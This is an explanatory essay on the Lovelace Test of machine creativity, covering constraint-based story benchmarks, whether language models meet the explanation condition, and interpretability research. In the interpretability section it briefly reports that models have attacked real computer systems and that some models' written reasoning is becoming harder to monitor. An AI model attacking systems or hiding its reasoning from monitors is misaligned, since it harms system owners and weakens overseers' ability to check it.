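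An evaluator could ask for originality as one of the constraints. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi note in *Creativity and Machine Learning* that the evaluators' choices determine which aspects of creativity the test covers, such as value, novelty or surprise. They consider the test effective because it suits any field and produces a number, but they object that it takes a great deal of human work and so cannot run automatically. If a single machine first fails at the sixth challenge from each of ten evaluators, the evaluators have to judge sixty artifacts and referees have to approve sixty tasks.

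### ChatGPT and the talking cat

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Noever and Ciolino gave it Riedl's example. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their paper, *The Turing Deception* (2022), includes the story ChatGPT wrote. Aliens abduct a boy named Jake, and a girl named Lily travels to their planet with a talking cat called Whiskers. She frees Jake, the three defeat the alien army, and they live happily ever after.

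Most evaluators would probably accept this story, though a strict one could object that Whiskers, described as a talking cat, never speaks, and that Lily and Jake save the world together. Noever and Ciolino had no panel, referee or series of harder requests, so they did not produce a score. Riedl's example had also been online for eight years and may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

Even so, the story meets or nearly meets a request that Riedl had given as an example when, by his account, no story generator could pass. Noever and Ciolino concluded that writing the prompt had become "the most creative aspect of getting good output", which counts against the test as a measure of creativity.

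### Can people recognise and enjoy AI art?

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, borrowed the test's name for a different kind of experiment. The participants were 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science. They rated how much they liked four pictures, tried to identify the AI-generated picture in each of five pairs, and judged three more pictures one at a time. Nearly all the AI images came from OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

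The participants were right 75.2 percent of the time with pairs and 46.4 percent with single pictures, about as often in the second case as if they had guessed. The results varied greatly from picture to picture. While 93.5 percent could tell Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* from an AI variation on it, perhaps because many of them knew the painting, only 21.7 percent recognised that DALL-E 2 had made a picture of a melancholy puppy in a diner in the style of Edward Hopper.

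Gajewska concludes that the machine deceived people at least 30 percent of the time in both formats. But participants judged 75.2 percent of the pairs correctly, so they were deceived only 24.8 percent of the time in that format. On average they liked the AI pictures about as much as the human ones, rating them 3.3 and 3.2 out of 5, but there were only two of each. They clearly preferred the AI picture in one matched pair and the human picture in the other, so the near-equal averages are weak evidence about AI art in general.

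The images also came from OpenAI's own social media accounts, where a company has good reason to post its best work. No evaluator set constraints for DALL-E 2 to meet. The study measured whether people could identify the machine and whether they liked its pictures, two criteria Riedl had deliberately left out of his test. Gajewska proposes using Riedl's procedure as a next step, giving a person and DALL-E 2 the same request.

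### Counting constraints

Tests that raise the number of constraints on a piece of writing have come closer to Riedl's scoring. Researchers have mostly used software to reduce the labour of judging.

In *CS4*, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) had six small language models revise basic stories to fit sets of 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints in about 500 words. GPT-4, a larger model, wrote the constraints and the basic story for each task, and another model checked the results. The researchers reasoned that a model asked for a story about a dragon can retell a good one from its training data, but has little to copy if the request is specific enough. This applies Riedl's "Google-proof" idea to training data.

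As the number of constraints rose from 7 to 39, the rate at which stories met them fell by about 35 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2 and about 20 percent for Google's Gemma. The researchers also compared versions of one model, OLMo, before and after training on human preferences. The later version was much better with 7 constraints but only slightly better with 31 or 39. The researchers suggest that this training helps a model choose good stories from its training data more than it helps the model compose new ones.

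Atmakuru and colleagues take a smaller drop in quality as a sign of greater creativity. The base version of OLMo wrote the worst stories at 39 constraints but ranks second of the six models by this measure, because it had less quality to lose. The researchers acknowledge that their scores mix creativity with other abilities, so an original writer who ignored instructions would do badly. They did not test any people, and Riedl's referee might well have vetoed 39 constraints in 500 words, which is about one for every thirteen words.

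Newer models still miss many requirements. *QUIET* (2026) tests models by having them fill gaps in stories. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 12 models for meeting constraints, at 0.763 out of 1, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.538.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on constraints that a simple program can check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. As in Lovelace 2.0, a text passed only if it met all of its constraints. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fell below a 50 percent success rate at seven constraints, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. Each added constraint on structure lowered performance twice as much as each added constraint on words, which confirms that the number of constraints alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

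Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent of one another, so the chances of meeting each constraint roughly multiply. A machine that meets any one constraint 90 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance of meeting seven together. In Riedl's series it must also pass every earlier round, so on average it would pass only about three rounds. At 99 percent reliability it would pass between eleven and twelve. Its score would almost quadruple because it had become more careful, with no change in how inventive it was.

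*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) used 160 tasks with requirements closer to Riedl's than Vasileva's rules are, since hers have little to do with what happens in a story. In one task, the heroine believes she is the last human alive, and the story has to reveal that she is an android with a broken memory chip. Six openly available models received each set of requirements either all at once or spread over five to nine messages. Spreading them out reduced the share of requirements met in the final stories from 85 to 74 percent and ratings for structure and coherence from 3.2 to 2.8 out of 5.

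In 180 of the comparisons, the two stories met the same share of requirements, but the stories written from a single message were still about a quarter of a point more coherent. Riedl's scoring would not capture that difference unless an evaluator had made coherence one of the constraints.

Lovelace 2.0 could also miss novelty. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models on eight tasks in creative writing, mathematics, coding and divergent thinking, which means producing many unusual ideas. They scored quality, novelty and diversity separately, and novelty scores often correlated weakly or even negatively with the other two. The largest models led smaller ones by about 15 percent in writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking.

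## The 2001 test applied to neural networks, 2019–2026

Riedl left the designer out of his test. Large language models have made the designer relevant again, because the people who build these models often cannot explain why they produce a particular text. Some writers think the models come close to passing the 2001 test or have already passed it. In 2020, Bringsjord anticipated this claim and rejected it.

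### Designers, weights and the knowledge base

The 2001 definition suits a program like BRUTUS, whose makers wrote its facts, rules and word lists by hand. The makers of a neural network write much less. They choose an architecture, which for a language model is a stack of layers that turn one list of numbers into another, and they write a training procedure. The network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part affects the next. It then predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network has billions of weights, set by this procedure rather than chosen by its makers.

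In the revised definition, H has to explain the output from A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. A language model's architecture is easy to identify, and so are its core functions, which are mostly multiplication and addition. The knowledge base is harder to identify. It could be the training text, which H's company collected, but the finished model does not normally look anything up in that text when writing. It could be the weights, which the model does use, but nobody can read them as statements. BRUTUS had an entry that made suns an analog of eyes, and Ferrucci could point to it. A language model may connect suns with eyes too, but many unlabelled weights contribute to the connection.

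The definition is also unclear about what H knows when the program is a language model. H may freeze the program and inspect any part of it, and an engineer at an AI company can print out every weight. Someone who had BRUTUS's knowledge base could largely understand it, but having a language model's weights is very different from understanding them. The definition does not specify whether H only needs to have this information or must also understand it.

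### A language model writes a story

The 2001 test can be applied to a story that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published from an unreleased model. According to Every's *openai says their llm can write creatively*, he asked for a "metafictional literary short story about AI and grief" and received 1,172 words. Some readers found the story deeply moving and others dismissed it as trash. Let A be the model, o the story and H the people at OpenAI who built the model. The results that follow are applications of the 2001 definition, not verdicts by its authors.

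The first condition holds, since A produced o, although Altman chose the form and the subject.

The repeatability condition also holds. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate routine draws one at random. A second run would probably produce a different story, but randomness that designers build in doesn't violate the condition.

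Whether the model meets the explanation condition depends on how much H has to explain. If a schematic explanation is enough, H can say that the network turned Altman's request into numbers, passed them through its layers, used the trained weights to calculate probabilities, drew a token, added it to the text and repeated the process about 1,500 times. This explanation refers to the architecture, the core functions and, if the weights count as a knowledge base, the knowledge base too. Bringsjord explained OTTER's proof in the same way. By this standard, the model fails the test because H can explain its output.

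If the test requires a detailed explanation, H must say why the plot took one turn rather than another. For BRUTUS, the answer was a rule or an entry in a list. For a neural network, H would have to identify what in the request and in the model's internal activity made that turn likely, and show that the plot would have gone differently without it. Designers often cannot do this, and when they can't, the model passes. The result therefore depends on which level of explanation the test requires, which is the dilemma Oppy and Dowe raised.

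### Two arguments that models pass, or nearly do

Paul Siemers argues in *The Lovelace Test Revisited* that models like ChatGPT pass comfortably. As Alvy (2026) summarises his reasoning in *El test de Lovelace es una versión más exigente*, H should be able to reconstruct an output concretely and in detail. But even a 500-word story may take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations, far more than anyone could retrace in the year or two that Bringsjord allowed.

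The figure is plausible. A network performs about two operations per weight for each token, and 500 words are roughly 670 tokens. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations. A person doing one operation a second without a break would take more than four million years.

But H can use computers to rerun the whole calculation and save every number. A program that works out a trillion digits of π also takes more steps than anyone could follow by hand, yet a page or two of mathematics explains all of them. H has no comparably short explanation of the story's plot, but Siemers's count doesn't rule one out.

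Siemers also suggests that the test may measure only unpredictability. But a language model is unpredictable partly because of the random draw, which H understands. If OpenAI switched off the draw and had the model always choose the most probable token, the model would write essentially the same story every time, and H still could not say why the plot went as it did.

Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) are more cautious. They ask who is the source of a model's output. In supervised learning, they think it is the expert who labels the examples. Generative models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learn without an expert's labels, which they write brings these models "closer to passing the Lovelace test".

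However, people still wrote the training text, and companies now usually add training on human preferences, which brings back something like the expert. The argument does weaken the idea that the designers really wrote a model's stories, but it doesn't settle whether the credit belongs to the machine or to the millions of people whose writing it learned from.

Oktar and his co-authors add a requirement that is not in the 2001 definition. To pass, they claim, a system must be able to tell itself from others, especially its creator, so that it can claim the product as its own. They propose a written version of the mirror test that psychologists use on animals, in which a program must work out whether it is exchanging messages with someone else, a mimic or itself. However, a program might learn to recognise its own messages without ever originating a story.

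### How much interpretability researchers can explain

Better evidence about the explanation condition comes from interpretability, research that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal workings. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into components that people can interpret and describing how those interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now gives more weight to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith had described a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards practical problems.

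These teams have the weights and are paid to understand them, so they are about as close to H as anyone. But they were trying to explain whole models, while H has to explain only one story. Partial tools may help with that. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. The original lens averages many measurements of how internal activity affects output, some of them very noisy. The new one sorts the activity into clusters, fits each separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings. The improved lens might show that a model represented an idea of the ending well before writing it. H would still have to explain why the model produced that ending rather than another.

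A designer who tried to explain a model's output might get further than the general state of the field suggests. Lindsey's team already investigates incidents such as models attacking real computer systems, and tries to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But companies have little reason to spend two years explaining a plot twist in a story. A story may therefore lack an explanation only because nobody has looked for one, whereas the definition requires that H *cannot* explain it.

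H could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but Lindsey reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some researchers are far more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of weights. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last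 layer of one early image model made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent did. He presents his view as a working hypothesis.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose architectures are secret. It seems reasonable to the same writer that some of it would. Even then, knowing what each neuron responds to would give H only the parts of an explanation. H would still have to show how a great many neurons together produced one turn of plot.

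If Cammarata is right and researchers take that further step, a language model that passed the test could later fail it without any change to the model or its story.

### Creativity or opacity

The obvious objection to a pass on the detailed reading is that it shows only that the network is opaque. A network that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs can also be opaque. A language model produces its clichés the same way as its best sentences, and H may be no better at explaining the clichés. If a model writes both a marvellous story and a hackneyed one, the explanation condition gives no reason to credit it with only the first.

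Bringsjord and his colleagues could answer that the condition was meant to rule out the designers as the source of the output, not to measure quality. It does that reasonably well for a language model, but it doesn't rule out the training text as the source. Suppose a model reproduces the plot of a forgotten story from 1920 in new words, and nobody at the company has read the story. H cannot explain where the plot came from, so the model passes by copying. This could hardly have happened with BRUTUS, because its makers had supplied everything in it themselves.

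An article in *Every* connects the 2001 test with a higher standard, transformational creativity, which changes how people think about a whole form, as James Joyce's *Ulysses* did for the novel. The article cites researchers who conclude that language models can at best explore existing styles or combine familiar ideas, because they generate text one token at a time. That reason is weak, since Joyce also wrote one word at a time. The 2001 definition is also much less demanding than transformational creativity, since even a thoroughly conventional story can meet it.

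Stavrovsky (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity*, objects that both versions of the Lovelace Test are essentially behaviourist and so cannot prove that a machine thinks. This is right about Lovelace 2.0. The 2001 test does require H to examine the machine's internal workings, but the machine passes only if H cannot explain how it produced its output, so a pass gives no positive evidence about the process that produced it.

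### Bringsjord and Marks on black boxes

Bringsjord discussed these systems in interviews with Mind Matters, a website that the Discovery Institute publishes through its Walter Bradley Center. Robert Marks, the engineering professor who interviewed him in 2020, directed the center. Its appeal for donations refers to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The center therefore has a declared interest in showing that machines fall short of humans, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

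In the second part of Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord, who had criticized AI systems as black boxes, predicts that their developers will cite this criticism in their defense, since a black box meets one of his criteria. He agrees that the systems are black boxes but replies that their tasks are simple. Staying in a lane is a simple function, even if nobody knows how a self-driving car's network came to approximate it. Go has a perfect strategy that people can define, so AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion, "really doesn't count". A short story would be "rather a different affair", because nobody has an algorithm for writing like Flannery O'Connor.

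This argument works against AlphaGo but not against a language model. Nobody can define the function that maps a request to a good story, so storytelling is the kind of task to which Bringsjord thinks the test applies.

His other, broader reply is that engineers plan the set-up for learning in advance, which he thinks "precludes creativity". In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, posted in December 2022, he says "We know what's inside those systems" because engineers started the learning process and knew what data it would use, all of it old. Like Riedl's claim about deducing the training data, this explains how A came to exist, not how it produced o. A novelist's parents and teachers might know everything about her education without knowing how she wrote her novel.

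Bringsjord thought that deep learning called for changes to the test. In the first part of *Thinking Machines?*, he says he would now replace H with an "ideal observer" who knows everything that went into the system. If even that observer could not explain the system's output, he says, it would be astonishing. He compares this with the position of neuroscientists, who have "literally no idea" how a brain produced a page of John Updike's *The Witches of Eastwick*.

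The change deals with designers who simply don't know enough, but the word "command" brings back the old ambiguity. If it means only that the observer has all the data and weights, an AI company's engineers are already nearly in that position, and they often can't explain what their models produce. If it means that the observer also understands everything those numbers do, the observer could explain any program's output, and no program could pass the test, as Riedl said.

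Bringsjord said that a novel "of the right sort" would convince him, provided the machine had no stored novel or passages from, say, Proust. This would be hard to establish for a language model. Marks and the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras point out in Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (2025) that somebody would have to check every source the model had learned from. A computer could search for copied sentences if the company gave access to its training data, but a borrowed plot in new wording would be much harder to find.

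By 2022 Bringsjord required a machine to produce a remarkable artifact that, like Proust's prose in his view, does not derive from earlier work. He also required everyone who knows the system to examine all of it and swear that they have "no clue how the machine is doing this". The first requirement supplies the standard of quality that the 2001 definitions lacked, and it would exclude the retold plot from 1920. The second is stricter than the original explanation condition, because a designer may have several clues and still be unable to explain the output. Even the partial readings that interpretability tools now provide might make a machine fail.

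He still held, as he had in 1998, that great fiction needs an author with feelings, which machines lack. But neither definition mentions consciousness. If a machine wrote the novel, he would have to give up either this premise or the test.

Marks applied the test in Mind Matters' *Did the GPT3 Chatbot Pass the Lovelace Creativity Test?* and decided that GPT-3 "flunks". It answered that 1111 times 2 was 22. For 3x + 234 = 567, it gave 123 and then 135, but the answer is 111. It also failed to count the six words in "Does this question contain ten words?" Marks concluded that it had learned how words go together but none of the mathematics in its training text.

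Later models do far harder mathematics, but the mistakes in arithmetic were irrelevant even at the time. A program can get arithmetic wrong and still write things its programmers can't explain. Marks allowed that a future system might do algebra, but said that people would have to train it to, and that the creativity would be theirs. By that reasoning, no new ability could ever be evidence that a machine is creative.

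Marks had been more generous in the 2020 interview, suggesting that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without further programming. Bringsjord called that mere problem-solving, a long way from origination. Language models come close to Marks's example, since they do many things that nobody programmed separately. testingthewaters quotes researchers who wrote in 2021 that the creators of large models routinely discover abilities they had not known about, even years after training.

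Marks states the question more exactly in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*. He writes that programs often surprise him too, and that what matters is whether the programmer, "looking back", can explain the result. A designer could fully expect a machine to write good stories and still be unable to explain any of them. This answers Mappouras's 2025 objection that the test contradicts itself because a designer who sets out to build a creative machine should not be surprised when it works.

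### A proof that a machine found

Bringsjord told Mind Matters that no machine could turn a given sentence into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. ChatGPT wrote its story about Whiskers the talking cat in the same month the interview appeared. Bringsjord also said that AI had never made a meaningful contribution to mathematics, and he named the frontiers of mathematics and logic, along with the novel, as places where he expected machines to fail.

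In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). This closely resembles the hypothetical case from 2001, in which OTTER settles a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

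OTTER searched by logical steps under rules that its makers understood, so its log showed both why the proof was valid and how the program had found it. The nine mathematicians could go through the OpenAI model's proof line by line and explain why the conjecture is false, but this explains o, not how A produced it. The explanation condition requires the latter, which on the detailed reading means explaining why the model tried this approach and gave up others.

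Any working the model wrote down might partly explain how it reached its result, but only as far as the model put its reasoning into words. The model fails on the schematic reading, because H can again point to the weights and the sampling, but it passes on the detailed reading if its designers cannot reconstruct how it reached the result.

The opacity objection is weaker here than against the story, because gibberish cannot pass for a proof and the result was new. But the explanation condition plays no part in either reason. If OpenAI's researchers traced the whole discovery and found that the model had joined two known techniques that nobody had thought to combine, the model would fail the 2001 test. Mathematicians do not lose credit for their discoveries when historians trace them in the same way.
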